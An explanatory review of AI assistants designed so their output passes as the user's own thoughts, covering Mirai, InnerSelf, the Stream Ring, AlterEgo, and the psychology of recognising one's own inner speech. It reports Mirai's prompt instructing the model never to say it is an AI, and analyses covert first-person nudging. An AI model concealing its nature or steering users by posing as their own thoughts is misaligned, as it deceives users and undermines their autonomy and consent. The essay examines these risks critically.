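# AI assistants designed to be indistinguishable from the user's own thoughts: evidence, risks and norms

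## What it would mean for an AI's words to pass as your own thoughts

Developers of some AI assistants try to make the output feel like part of the user's own thinking. They clone the user's voice, phrase output in the first person, send replies through the bones of the skull so that nobody else hears them, or finish sentences while the user is still typing. No single field covers whether such output can pass for a thought, or whether it matters if it does. Psychologists study how people recognise their own thoughts and memories, designers study how people use the products, and philosophers and lawyers argue about what makes a decision a person's own.

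An example helps to distinguish these strands. Suppose someone is choosing between two health insurance plans on a laptop. One costs less each month but covers less of any hospital bill. The person is wearing an earbud that runs an AI assistant with access to the screen. As the cursor moves between the plans, the earbud plays "I should take the cheaper one" in a clone of the wearer's voice. The wearer buys the cheaper plan.

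The case is invented, but *Mirai* (Fang, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar prototype that plays unprompted first-person lines in a clone of the wearer's voice. The cheaper plan may well be the right advice for a healthy person with savings. The case doesn't specify what the wearer thought between hearing the sentence and making the purchase. The wearer may have mistaken the sentence for their own thought as it arrived. They may have known that the assistant produced it, but a month later will remember having worked it out alone. Or they may have known, never forgotten, and simply agreed with it.

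### Felt, remembered or accepted

Output counts as *felt as one's own* if the user, on hearing or reading it, experiences it as a thought they are having. The insurance sentence would therefore have to pass for inner speech, which is silent talking to oneself. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, define it as "the subjective experience of language in the absence of overt and audible articulation", but add that this definition is too simple, because such experiences differ in how they feel, whether they address anybody and how closely they resemble speech aloud. Fernyhough's model distinguishes an expanded form, which keeps the sounds and turn-taking of conversation, from a condensed form, which has lost most of its grammar and sound. The condensed form is the default in this model, and people shift to the expanded one under stress or when a task is hard. If that is right,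 a complete sentence such as "I should take the cheaper one" might pass as the user's own thought while they are struggling with the small print of a policy, but seem foreign on a quiet walk.

An earbud also makes a sound, unlike inner speech. A cloned voice makes the output sound like the wearer, but that isn't enough for the wearer to confuse it with a thought. People hear themselves on voicemail without making that mistake.

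Braun, Debener and colleagues (2018), in *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, separate two feelings that normally occur together. The sense of ownership is the feeling that a body part, a feeling or a thought is mine, and the sense of agency is the feeling of producing an action or, on wider uses of the term, a thought. Either can fail, as in thought insertion, a symptom of schizophrenia in which people experience a thought in their own mind as not theirs. The insurance wearer would make the opposite mistake by claiming a sentence that came from outside. Thought insertion shows that people can lose the sense of having thought something, but not that an earbud could create it.

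To find out whether users experience an assistant's words as their own thoughts, a researcher would have to interrupt them within a second or two of the earbud playing something and ask whether they had just heard it or thought it. A questionnaire at the end of the day would not measure this. The researcher would also have to ask when the earbud had played nothing, since otherwise a wearer who claims every sentence as a thought would look the same as one who cannot tell the difference.

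The worry is that people who mistook an AI's words for their own thoughts would not question the motives behind them. Someone who hears an insurance broker say "take the cheaper one" can ask what the broker earns on the sale, but nobody asks that about a passing thought. People could still reject the AI's suggestion, as they often reject their own passing thoughts.

Output is *remembered as one's own* when the user knew at the time that the AI produced it but later recalls it as their own idea. This is a failure of source monitoring, the mental process of judging where a thought or memory came from. According to the source monitoring framework, the leading theory of this process, memories carry no label of their origin, so people infer it from what the memory contains. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers hearing a news story but no pictures, and concludes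 that it came from the radio and not from television. Psychologists use the term reality monitoring for judging whether something was perceived or imagined. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* links this closely to the ability to tell one's own thoughts and actions from other people's.

The earbud's design might matter on this theory because an unfamiliar voice and the word "you" would normally mark a remembered sentence as somebody else's. The earbud removes both cues by speaking in the first person and in a clone of the wearer's voice. The remaining clues are the memory of a sound in the ear, if the wearer kept it, and having no memory of working the answer out. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) explains that when such features are not distinctive enough, people fall back on cues like familiarity and ease, which are poor guides to origin. It also distinguishes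 source memory from item memory, which is only the knowledge that one has met something before, so the wearer could remember the sentence perfectly but not where it came from.

This kind of error, or source confusion, can lead a person to claim the AI's idea or disown one of their own. Zindulka and colleagues point out that both can be harmful. Someone who finds an AI's mistake in a document and remembers it as their own may think less of their expertise, while someone who remembers AI text as their own may trust the document more than they should. A person who wrongly discloses their own idea as the AI's loses credit for it. In the insurance case, if it later emerged that the insurer had been paying the maker of the assistant, a wearer who remembered the idea as their own would see no reason to look at the policy again.

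To detect whether wearers mistake the assistant's words for their own thoughts, researchers need to test them after a delay, because a wearer who correctly attributes a sentence to the assistant two seconds later may still misattribute it a month later. They also need a record of what the assistant produced, so that they can check the wearer's account against it.

In the last and most ordinary case, output is *accepted as one's own*, meaning that the user knows the AI produced it and adopts it as expressing what they think. People did this with other people's words long before AI. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Owning what one did not make*, describe a manager who approves an email that a secretary drafted. Both know that the secretary wrote it and that the manager is responsible for sending it.

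Acceptance is easy to mistake for psychological ownership, the feeling that a text or idea is "mine", which *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) distinguishes from legal ownership. According to Hong and colleagues, the feeling grows through controlling the thing, coming to know it intimately and putting something of oneself into it. The insurance wearer did little of this with the sentence itself, which lasted about two seconds, though they might have spent an evening telling the assistant about their finances. They could agree that the cheaper plan is best without feeling any attachment to the sentence. The feeling is also an unreliable guide to who did the work. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Is It Mine or Not Mine?* that people can feel more or less ownership than their contribution justifies.

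A wearer who knows the words came from the assistant may still agree with them out of habit rather than from their own judgement. Tests of perception and memory cannot settle which it was, because the wearer has made no mistake about the source. It would be more useful to ask the wearer for reasons, explain how the assistant arrived at its recommendation, and see whether the wearer still stands by the choice.

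In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026) distinguishes who pressed the button from who formed the intention. Kong calls the feeling of having originated and committed to a decision "decision-level agency", and notes that researchers have almost never measured it separately from control over movements and their effects. Measuring it would help, but a high score would be hard to interpret, since a wearer might report complete authorship of the decision either because the assistant had no influence or because the wearer didn't notice it.

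These possibilities can also follow one another. A wearer may accept the advice knowing it came from the assistant, and a month later tell a friend, "I worked out that the cheaper one was better". The assistant may also influence the choice without any of them. The wearer might recognise the sentence as the assistant's, find it irritating, and still compare the plans on price because price was the last thing anyone mentioned. So a finding that people mistake AI output for their own thinking does not show that it changed their minds, or vice versa.

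### Ghostwriting and mind reading

Much writing about AI and authorship concerns words that deceive other people, as when a student hands in an essay that a chatbot wrote or a manager sends condolences that a chatbot phrased. Only the sender knows where the words came from. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) is named for users who do not feel that they own an AI-generated text but still declare themselves its authors. The insurance case is close to the reverse, because the wearer may not claim authorship to anyone and is the one who might be mistaken about where the words came from.

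*AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, draws a similar line. It places the ways researchers relate AI to the self on a scale from separate to merged. In 24 papers, the AI is a "representative extension" that speaks or acts for a person in front of others. Ghostwriting fits this category. In 54 papers, the AI is an "intimate mirror" that becomes part of the user's inner dialogue (a paper can fall into more than one category). The earbud is closer to an intimate mirror, but it delivered a recommendation instead of reflecting the user's own feelings and memories to prompt self-understanding.

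Reading a person's thoughts is different from supplying them, and a product can do either without the other. The insurance earbud needs no access to the wearer's mind, because it gets enough information from the screen. A device that turned silent speech into text messages would read the wearer's thoughts without supplying any.

Some products do both, which is probably why people confuse the two. AlterEgo, a headset that began at the MIT Media Lab in 2018 and became a company in 2025, lets a user put a question to a computer without opening their mouth and hear the answer by bone conduction. The project page, MIT Media Lab's *AlterEgo*, describes the user's experience of this exchange as "completely internal". Quittner's *'Near Telepathic' Wearable Lets You Communicate Silently With Devices* reports that the device detects faint signals in the muscles of the face and throat when a person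 deliberately forms words in silence, and that it does not read brain activity. It would not detect a stray doubt about the insurance plan that the user never put into words. The answer the user hears is the part that bears on whether an AI's words can pass as one's own thoughts.

Reading a person's thoughts threatens mental privacy, while supplying them raises the issue of cognitive liberty, the claimed right to control one's own mental processes, free from unwanted interference. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) traces this idea through two decades of argument about drugs, brain devices and surveillance, citing Sententia (2004) and Ienca and Andorno (2017). *AI as IA* (2025) raises the possibility that a device that only monitors a person's attention could also violate cognitive liberty, even if it respected their privacy. For the earbud, the main difficulty is deciding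 whether the interference is unwanted, because the wearer presumably bought it.

### Telling, mattering and agreeing

We first need evidence on whether people can tell an AI's words from their own thoughts. Neither a developer's intentions for how a product should feel nor a user's remark that it felt natural can answer this. The answer may differ between the moment of hearing and a month later, and between a voice in the ear and a suggested phrase in grey at the end of a half-typed sentence.

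Another question is whether mistaking an AI's words for their own thoughts changes what people believe and do. To answer it, researchers have to compare the disguised advice with the same advice in an obviously foreign voice, or with no advice at all. If wearers bought the cheaper plan equally often whether they heard the sentence in their own voice or a stranger's, the advice might have influenced them, but the disguise would have had no additional effect.

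The insurance sentence looks like a nudge, a change in how choices are presented that steers behaviour without removing options or greatly changing incentives. Both plans stayed on the screen and neither price changed. *A Review of Nudges* (Congiu and Moscati, 2022) takes this definition from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who made the term popular. But Thaler and Sunstein also require that a nudge be easy and inexpensive to avoid. A user can easily take out an earbud, but someone who hasn't noticed that a suggestion came from a machine will find it harder to set it aside for that reason.

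Finally, whether anything is wrong if the wearer agreed to use such an assistant depends on autonomy, which means governing oneself by beliefs and motives that are one's own. Theories differ on what makes them one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) defines autonomy as living by reasons that a person takes as their own and that are not the product of manipulation or distortion. A wearer who mistook the earbud's words for their own thinking would automatically meet the first condition, so their autonomy would depend entirely on the second.

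Informed consent is voluntary agreement by someone who understands what they agree to and can withdraw. Suppose the wearer switched on the cloned voice during set-up, three weeks before choosing a plan. They agreed freely and knew that the device would speak as them. But they could have understood that they might mistake its words for their own thoughts only if such mistakes are possible, so judging whether their consent was informed requires knowing whether wearers can tell the two apart. Withdrawal raises a similar problem, because the wearer can switch the assistant off at any time but can refuse a particular suggestion as the assistant's only if they recognise where it came from.

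However, people reasonably arrange to be influenced later, as when a smoker asks a friend to talk them out of the next cigarette. Fang and colleagues build their prototype around goals that the user sets in advance. The assistant's sentence would look much more like requested help if the wearer choosing insurance had told it to keep them from overspending, but not if nobody had ever asked whether they cared more about the monthly price or the hospital bill.

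*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) goes further and denies that surface consent is evidence of autonomy. A person under coercion may state a decision firmly, and a person who has gradually handed their judgement to a system may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement. Judging autonomy instead requires examining how the decision came about: whether there were real alternatives, whether the reasons were the user's own and whether the user could have disagreed. The insurance wearer had a real alternative open in the next window. It is much harder to establish whether the reasons were their own, and asking the wearer may not settle it.

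## Products and prototypes built to feel like part of the user

The insurance earbud doesn't exist, but developers have built most of its parts. Mirai comes closest, because it plays unprompted sentences in a clone of the wearer's voice. InnerSelf and the Stream Ring also answer in a copy of the user's voice, but generally only after the user has spoken. AlterEgo lets the user hold the whole exchange without making a sound. Some of the same technology helped Bradford Smith, who cannot speak, keep up his side of a conversation.

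### Mirai

Fang and colleagues built Mirai from a webcam, Bluetooth headphones and commercial AI models. During set-up, the user gives a goal, such as eating better, and describes the person they would like to be. Software from ElevenLabs clones the user's voice. The camera and microphone then stay on. The camera takes five frames a second, and the system processes them in batches of ten, each covering about two seconds. It discards blurred and near-identical frames, and OpenAI's GPT-4o describes the rest in a sentence or two.

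A second AI module then classifies whether the scene is relevant to the user's goal. In the examples that Fang and colleagues wrote for the classifier, a bag of crackers on a kitchen table is relevant to healthy eating, but a bag of chips on a café table, next to some sketches, isn't. To avoid nagging the wearer, the system triggers a response only when a scene becomes relevant, or at every third time step while it stays relevant. Even then, the model that writes the lines can output nothing, for instance if the wearer is talking to somebody.

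Fang and colleagues instruct this model to write one short sentence in the first person, as someone whose good habit is already part of their identity. They also tell it, "Never say you are an AI assistant." Although the wearer set up the device and knows what it is, this instruction removes the most obvious clue to where a sentence came from, and a wearer who asked the voice what it was might not be told that it is an AI. The instruction may only be a way to keep the chatbot in character.

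Three scripted scenes illustrate the prompts, which Fang and colleagues call nudges. In the first, the user reaches for a soda and hears "My body deserves better than this", then reaches for a chocolate bar and hears "No way. I'll stick with the apples, real energy, no crash." In the second, the voice gets a programmer to stop watching YouTube and, two hours later, to stand up and stretch. In the third, the user falters while asking a boss for a promotion, and the voice supplies "For instance, I manage the project deadlines". The user then makes this point to the boss, who has no way of knowing that it came from the AI.

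Even in the designers' own script, the user in the soda scene is "startled" by the voice, so the user experiences the sentence as an interruption rather than a passing thought.

Mirai's users choose their goals and can talk back to the voice. Fang and colleagues suggest an indicator light to make the recording more transparent but describe no mute button, so wearers who want quiet would presumably have to take off the headphones. A start-up also called Mirai, whose founding team has a background at the MIT Media Lab, offers conversations with a clone of the user's voice that embodies "the best version of themselves", according to Boston University's team profile.

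### InnerSelf and the Stream Ring

*InnerSelf* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for people who talk to themselves harshly. The user says aloud what is bothering them. Software estimates their emotion from their words and the sound of their voice, and GPT-4 chooses a calming or reframing method and writes a reply. The user hears the reply in a clone of their own voice, with the pitch, volume and speed adjusted to their mood. Someone who says "I'll NEVER be good at this" might hear back "I CAN get better at this".

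InnerSelf replies when the user speaks, but Dai and colleagues also imagine it sending reminders, for example about a plan for coping with stress at work. The user can read the conversation afterwards, which would help someone who later wondered whether a comforting idea had been their own and thought to check.

Dai and colleagues suggest listening through bone-conduction headphones, which send sound through the skull. People often dislike recordings of themselves because they normally hear their own speech partly through bone, while a recording reaches them only through the air. Bone conduction should therefore make the clone easier to recognise as the user's own voice, although a user who recognises it has still noticed that they are hearing a voice.

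Sandbar, a New York start-up that Mina Fahmi and Kirak Hong founded in 2023, makes the Stream Ring, a consumer product based on a similar idea. According to *Introducing Stream Ring* (Brandon, 2025), the wearer raises a hand to their lips, holds down a small touchpad and talks. The ring vibrates to confirm that it is listening, and a phone app shows the transcript. The answer plays through the wearer's earbuds, and the app saves it as text. Brandon does not describe the ring starting a conversation.

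The answering voice, which Sandbar calls "Inner Voice", is modelled on the wearer's own. Notebookcheck describes it as the default setting. To create it, the wearer reads out a passage containing a wide range of English sounds. Sandbar promises "the feeling of talking with yourself" in a press release quoted in Gizmodo's *This AI Recorder Ring Deepfakes Your Voice*. Fahmi told Brandon that the voice works best when it is either identical to the wearer's or 80% similar, and that Sandbar aims for 80%. It is unclear how anyone would measure this, but aiming for less than a perfect copy suggests that Sandbar does not want wearers to mistake the voice for their own.

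The wearer has more control over the Stream Ring than over Mirai. The ring listens only while they hold the touchpad, and a tap stops the assistant mid-reply (Wareable, *Sandbar's Stream Ring records your voice notes instead of health and sleep*). The voice is optional, though Brandon reports that most testers kept it.

Sandbar opened preorders for the ring in November 2025, at $249 for silver and $299 for gold, and promised to start shipping in summer 2026. It is unclear whether it met that date. Brandon tried the ring in a demo at Sandbar's offices as preorders opened, so the account describes a first impression, not months of daily use. Brandon was "startled to hear an oddly familiar voice", compared the experience to talking to an alter ego, and asked the ring what it thought of being a voice twin. It replied that it felt "like being my echo". Asking the question suggests that Brandon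 still treated the ring as separate from their own thoughts. Brandon also writes that the ring is "100% accurate" and does not hallucinate, but a demo could not establish that.

### AlterEgo

AlterEgo waits for the user to ask a question silently and answers by bone conduction, whereas Mirai watches the user's surroundings and interrupts. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab worked on both. AlterEgo uses bone conduction to leave the ears open so that the user can still hear the room, which is a different purpose from InnerSelf's. The MIT Media Lab does not specify whose voice the user hears or how to silence it without removing the headset.

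The claim that users experience the exchange as "completely internal" could mean that it is private, in that the user doesn't speak or visibly move and nobody nearby hears the answer. That is a plausible description of the hardware. The claim could also mean that the answer seems to users like their own thought. The project page leans towards this second meaning when it says that using the device is "like speaking to one's self", but it offers no evidence for it. A phone call over a bone-conduction headset is also inaudible to bystanders, but the listener still knows that someone has called.

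The MIT Media Lab also says users can exchange messages with other people this way. A sentence heard through the skull might then come from a computer or another person, and the user would need some way to tell who or what sent it.

The MIT Media Lab reports that the 2018 paper introducing AlterEgo found a median word accuracy of 92%. This figure measures how well the device recognises what the user silently says, not whether the user could mistake its answers for their own thoughts.

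### Bradford Smith and Grok

Smith cannot speak because he has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. He was the third person to receive a brain implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-computer interface company, and he uses it to move a cursor and type on a virtual keyboard. In 2025 he began using Grok, the chatbot from another of Musk's companies, to communicate faster.

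In ABC Tech's *Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate using AI* (2025), Smith describes an app for live conversation that listens to the people around him and "gives me options to say in response". It uses Grok 3 and a clone of his voice from before he lost it. Tangermann reports in *Nonverbal Elon Stan* that Smith also used Grok to draft replies on X, Musk's social media platform. Smith said, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

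Smith accepted the drafts as his own, much as the manager did with the secretary's email. The clone restores his old voice, which other people would recognise as his. It doesn't raise the problem that Mirai's does, because he uses it to speak to them.

The doubts about authorship came from the readers' side. Smith had announced on X, "I am typing this with my brain", and invited questions. Someone reading the answers might reasonably have assumed that he had composed every word. Tangermann credits MIT Technology Review with pointing out that using Grok could make authorship unclear. Smith's statement makes clear who is accountable for the replies, but readers can't tell from it which phrases or jokes were his.

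It is harder to tell how far a list of options shapes what Smith says. Approving a reply is much quicker than typing one with a cursor, and in a live conversation it may be the only way to answer before the subject changes. But Smith can only pick from what Grok offers, and the answer he would have liked best may not be on the list. Musk's companies supply the implant, the chatbot and the platform, so someone worried about a slant in the options couldn't count on one supplier to check another. None of this shows that Grok changed Smith's opinions. Without an AI draft, a man who cannot speak would often have to give a much shorter reply or none at all.

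### Why designers want the AI to sound like the user

Restoring speech is probably the strongest reason to build such systems. The MIT Media Lab says a primary focus of AlterEgo is to help people with speech impairments, including those caused by ALS and multiple sclerosis. That goal justifies reading silent speech and, as with Smith, speaking to others in the user's voice. It is a weaker reason for playing an AI's words back to the user as though they were the user's own.

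Fang and colleagues, who built Mirai, make the best case for an assistant that speaks without being asked. They start from the gap between what people intend and what they do. Therapy can help someone set a sensible goal, but the therapist isn't there when the person reaches for a soda, and a habit-tracking app doesn't help until the user opens it. Advice has to arrive within seconds to be useful, and only a system that monitors the user and speaks first can deliver it in time. The advice also serves a goal that the user chose, which distinguishes Mirai from an advertisement.

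The researchers have separate reasons for using a cloned voice and the word "I". They cite research suggesting that people pay more attention to their own voice and remember more of what they hear in it. Dai and colleagues also cite a study by Kim and Song in which alarms in users' own voices made them more likely to complete daily tasks. For the first person, Fang and colleagues draw on work by Dominick and Cole, who suggested that people keep to a goal better when they make it part of their identity ("I am someone who eats well") than when they only set it.

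If this is right, the features that might cause source confusion also make the advice work. Changing "I'll stick with the apples" to "you should have an apple" would make the source clearer, but might also make the prompt easier to ignore. But the studies support Mirai only indirectly, because a person who sets an alarm in their own voice knows when it will go off and what it will say, while Mirai's wearer knows neither.

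The designers also want to give users privacy from other people in the room. AlterEgo's user can ask a question in a meeting without anyone noticing. Brandon argues that few people would take out a phone in a busy coffee shop to record something deeply private, but that covering the mouth with a hand, as Stream Ring users can, is natural. Neither design does much to keep the user's words private from the company that handles them. Gizmodo reports that the ring relies on AI models in the cloud, and that Sandbar says it encrypts recordings in transit and in storage.

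Sandbar also presents the use of the wearer's own voice as a way to avoid creating a companion. Some users form intense relationships with chatbots, and a product with its own name, character and pleasant voice encourages this. A product that sounds like the user gives them no separate character to become attached to. Fahmi told Brandon that being able to interrupt the ring makes it feel less like a companion or an assistant and more like "an extension of you that's fully in your control".

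This is a serious argument, but while a companion with its own name and voice may be easier to grow fond of, it is also harder to mistake for oneself. The Stream Ring also has a manner of its own. Sandbar designed it to be curious, compassionate and concise, and it adapts to its owner. Fahmi noticed that an investor's ring was "way sharper" with the investor than his own was with him. He says his ring mostly sounds like him because it shares his experience, though it sometimes pushes back. A wearer might find it hard to separate their own manner from the one Sandbar designed.

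Hong hopes people will get to know themselves better by talking to the ring. His example is learning from his old notes how often he talks about gardening. But he found this by scrolling through things he had said himself, and he could have learned the same from an ordinary notes app.

Some designers also see risks. In *The Goldilocks Time Window for Proactive Interventions in Wearable AI Systems*, Fang, Zulfikar and colleagues (2025) warn that unsolicited help from these systems may become intrusive and create dependency. They propose that the system adapt the timing of its interventions to the context. Better timing should make the voice less annoying, but it might also make its remarks harder to tell from the wearer's thoughts, since wearers are most likely to claim a remark as their own when it arrives just as they were about to think the same thing.

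### What the developers have tested

As far as their publications show, none of these developers has tested whether users mistake the output for their own thoughts.

Fang and colleagues found that Mirai took an average of 920 milliseconds, over 100 interactions, to process speech, generate a reply and voice it. They note that this is under the one-second limit for preserving a user's "flow of thought". The limit comes from usability engineering and describes how long people can wait for a computer without losing their train of thought, so a reply can meet it without feeling like a thought. The 920 milliseconds also exclude network delays, and the breakdown doesn't list the two seconds of video that the system collects before it can comment on an object such as a soda.

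InnerSelf has even less evidence behind it, since Dai and colleagues only plan to run user studies. According to TBPN Digest's *Sandbar's Stream ring records voice notes and controls music with a touchpad* (2025), Sandbar's founders tried out prototypes for a year and a half on people without a technical background. Those who said they used the ring every day included a marketing professor and a bodywork coach. This is some evidence that people find the ring convenient. Together with the testers' preference for keeping the Inner Voice, it also suggests that many get used to hearing answers in their own voice. But people could like the voice because they always know what it is.

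Fang and colleagues think researchers should next study whether Mirai changes behaviour over the long term, whether its effect fades as wearers get used to the voice, and whether hearing an idealised version of oneself changes a person's identity or creates a conflict with their current self. They do not propose asking wearers which sentences they heard from Mirai and which they thought themselves.

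## Laboratory research on how people recognise their own inner speech

Laboratory researchers have not directly tested whether people can tell an assistant's sentences from their own thoughts. But they have played people a syllable just as they silently said one, replaced the words people hear themselves say, and given people a virtual body that talks. How these results apply to an assistant speaking through an earbud depends on how people normally recognise speech as their own. Psychologists have two main explanations, one based on prediction and one on inference.

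### Prediction and the damped response

The prediction account began with eye movements. When people look across a room, its image slides over the retina, but the room seems to stay still. If they press on one eye with a finger, the room seems to tilt and shake. Wilkinson and Alderson-Day (2015), in *Voices and Thoughts in Psychosis*, trace the explanation to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz. When the brain sends the eye muscles a command to move, it uses information about that command to predict how the image will shift and to correct for it. A finger moves the eye without that command, so the brain makes no correction.

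*A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) describes how the brain would recognise a speaker's own speech. A plan to say a word sets off a motor command, which moves the mouth, tongue and larynx to produce a sound. Meanwhile, a transformed version of the command, called the corollary discharge, goes to the parts of the brain that process hearing. (Some researchers call it an efference copy, though it need not be an exact copy.) The brain uses it to predict what the speaker is about to hear, and compares the prediction with the sound that arrives. If the two match, the auditory cortex responds less strongly than it otherwise would, and the brain in effect tags the sound as self-made. If they don't, the response stays strong and the brain processes the error further.

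To test this, researchers usually ask people to say "ah" repeatedly, then play them the recording. The auditory cortex responds less when people speak than when they listen to the recording. It responds more strongly if researchers distort the sound of people's voices as they speak. In crickets, biologists have recorded from a single nerve cell that dampens the insect's hearing while it chirps. In humans, most studies infer the signal from the weaker response during speech. According to Whitford and Ford, proposals about where the brain makes the comparison are speculative.

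### Silent syllables

Inner speech is silent, so researchers cannot measure the brain's response to its sound. In *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech*, Whitford, Jack and colleagues (2017) instead played a real sound at the moment a person produced a silent one. Their 42 participants watched a line move across a screen towards a fixed line. When the two met, participants had to say "ba" or "bi" in their heads, and at the same instant their headphones played a recording of a man saying one or the other. In some blocks of trials, they only listened. If inner speech produces a corollary discharge, silently saying "ba" should reduce the brain's response to hearing "ba" but not to hearing "bi".

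The brain's early electrical response to a heard syllable, known as the N1, was smaller when people silently said the same syllable than when they silently said a different one or only listened. A mismatched silent syllable had no detectable effect. The reduction from a matching syllable was modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations.

Every participant heard the same man's voice, so this damping doesn't require hearing one's own voice. Timing does matter, since the same group found no damping in another experiment when the sound came a few hundred milliseconds before or after the silent syllable. Participants in the 2017 study rated how well they had followed the instructions, but not whether the sound had seemed to be theirs, so we learn little about what they experienced.

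Whitford, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech*, used the same test to study why some people with schizophrenia hear voices. One theory is that the damping fails, so patients mistake their own inner speech for somebody else's. The researchers compared 55 patients who were currently hearing voices, 44 patients with similar diagnoses who were not, and 43 healthy people. The healthy group showed the same damping as before, but the patients who were hearing voices showed a stronger response when the syllables matched.

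That supports the theory, but the results from the third group, the patients who weren't hearing voices, complicate it. The researchers expected these patients to resemble the healthy group, but their response was weaker when the syllables differed. Most of them had heard voices in the past, which may partly explain this. The patients who were hearing voices were also taking higher doses of antipsychotic medication on average, so the groups differed in more than their symptoms.

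### Whether a thought is like a movement

Wilkinson and Alderson-Day set out several objections to applying a theory of movement to thought. One is that inner speech isn't an action, so there is no command to copy. They find this unconvincing because electrodes have picked up slight muscle activity while people talk to themselves silently. The 2017 results, which came later, also count against this objection.

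A harder objection to answer is that a silent word, unlike a spoken one, makes no sound, so it is unclear what the brain would compare its prediction with. Some psycholinguists reply that inner speech is the prediction itself, which people experience without any sound following. But then there is no comparison to identify the speech as one's own, and the theory needs another way to explain how people get this wrong. Whitford's experiments don't settle the question, because they supply a real sound for the comparison.

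Results for a syllable such as "ba" may also not hold for whole sentences. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*, cite a study in which the damping weakened as people said faster and more complex strings of vowels. They suspect that the brain's prediction becomes less specific as speech gets more complicated, and that it may not cover meaning at all. If so, a wearer's brain might detect the difference between an assistant's voice and their own, but not between its advice and their own thoughts.

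Theorists often explain thought insertion in the same way as hearing voices, as inner speech that the brain has failed to recognise. Wilkinson and Alderson-Day ask why, in that case, some patients hear a voice while others report a foreign thought. On the usual description, people with inserted thoughts keep the sense of ownership, since the thought occurs in their own mind, but lose the sense of agency. Yet people also have obsessive and intrusive thoughts without any feeling of having produced them, and still regard these as their own.

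Wilkinson and Alderson-Day discuss two philosophers who look beyond the single thought to explain how people recognise it as their own. Johannes Roessler argues that people normally know their thoughts as steps in a train of thinking they are engaged in. Rachel Gunn argues that inserted thoughts don't fit the person's own experience and circumstances. If either is right, an assistant would have difficulty passing off a sentence on an unrelated subject as the wearer's own thought. But people are used to uninvited, intrusive thoughts, which suggests that a sentence wouldn't seem foreign merely because the wearer had no sense of producing it.

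### Inferring who did it

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that people work out afterwards whether they caused something, much as they work out the causes of other events. They tend to feel that they produced an action if they thought about it just beforehand, if the action was consistent with the thought, and if nothing else seems to have caused it.

*Self-observation of a virtual body-double engaged in social interaction reduces persecutory thoughts* (Gorisse, Senel and colleagues, 2021) describes one of Wegner's experiments. A helper stood behind the participant, whose own arms were out of sight, and reached forward under the participant's armpits. The participant heard an instruction to move, saw the helper's arms carry it out, and could come to feel that they were controlling those arms, even though no command from their own brain had moved them.

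The two accounts may both be right, since people could rely on prediction when they have one and on inference when they don't. But they have different implications for an earbud that plays the words "I should take the cheaper one". On the prediction account, the wearer has issued no command to say this, so nothing damps the response and the sentence should seem to come from outside, unless the wearer happens to be silently saying the same words at the same moment.

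Under the inferential account, the wearer could more easily mistake the assistant's sentence for their own thought. If they were already leaning towards the cheaper plan, the sentence follows soon after a thought that agrees with it. The main clue that the sentence isn't theirs is the earbud, which is an obvious alternative cause. Mistakes should therefore become more common as the assistant gets better at guessing what the wearer is thinking, and as the wearer gets used to the earbud. Researchers could distinguish between the accounts by playing a well-guessed sentence half a second late. The delay should prevent the damping, but people might still infer that the thought was theirs.

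### The Simulated Thoughts Paradigm

Amir, Ruimi and Bernstein (2021), in *Simulating thoughts to measure and study internal attention in mental health*, tried to make recordings that feel like thoughts. They wanted to study why some people get stuck on negative thoughts, but an experimenter can't make a particular thought occur at a particular moment. In their Simulated Thoughts Paradigm, participants rated 100 sentences for how often they had such thoughts and how the thoughts made them feel. For each person in the first study, the researchers chose 20 negative sentences, such as "I'm so alone", and 20 neutral ones, such as "I have class soon". They recorded the person saying these sentences, then filtered the recording to sound more like the person's voice as they hear it when speaking.

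In the first study, 48 people heard their sentences while sorting digits into odd and even. In the second, 74 people heard different sentences in each ear and pressed a button when one was repeated. The recordings clearly affected the participants. People who felt worse after hearing their negative sentences tended to be slower to shift their attention from the sentences to the digits (a correlation of 0.45).

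It is much less clear whether the sentences felt like thoughts. The researchers had told participants to listen "as if they were thoughts passing through your mind", and they acknowledge that they don't know how far people managed this or whether the sentences felt internal. Among the 57 participants they asked, those who found the sentences more like their own thoughts also identified with them more, with a correlation of 0.82. But people can identify strongly with a sentence without feeling that it came from them, as readers do with lines in a novel. The participants had also recorded the sentences themselves, so they knew where the voice came from. The study is weak evidence that people can feel a recording as their own thought, because the researchers told participants to pretend that it was.

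Amir and colleagues also didn't play the same sentences in another person's voice, so the effects may have come from the words alone. The words didn't very closely match what people normally thought, either. The negative sentences the researchers selected for each person averaged only 2.1 for frequency, on a scale from 1 (never having the thought) to 5 (having it a lot).

### Hearing oneself say a different word

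Lind and colleagues got people to mistake a recording for their own speech, though they tested speech aloud rather than inner speech. Their 78 Swedish-speaking participants took the Stroop test, in which they saw the name of one colour in letters of another and had to name the colour of the letters. They wore sound-isolating headphones that played their own voice back to them as they spoke. Four times in 250 trials, the software replaced their voice with a recording of a word they had said earlier. For example, someone who correctly said "grön" (green) would hear themselves say "grå" (grey). The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

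When the recording came within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the spoken word, participants detected 32% of the swaps, and they were certain about no more than 4%. When the timing was worse they detected 55.5%. Lind and colleagues concluded that in 85% of the undetected swaps, people believed they had said the word they heard:

| What the participant did | Share of undetected swaps |
|---|---|
| Gave the word they had heard as their answer | 38.5% |
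| Corrected themselves, for example by saying "no, green" | 16.5% |
| Answered with the word they had really said, but later told an interviewer they thought they had made a mistake | 29.7% |

The last group is weaker evidence because it relies on what people remembered at the end of the test. Even without that group, people accepted the false word in more than half of the undetected swaps. After ordinary trials, they correctly reported what they had said 99.4% of the time.

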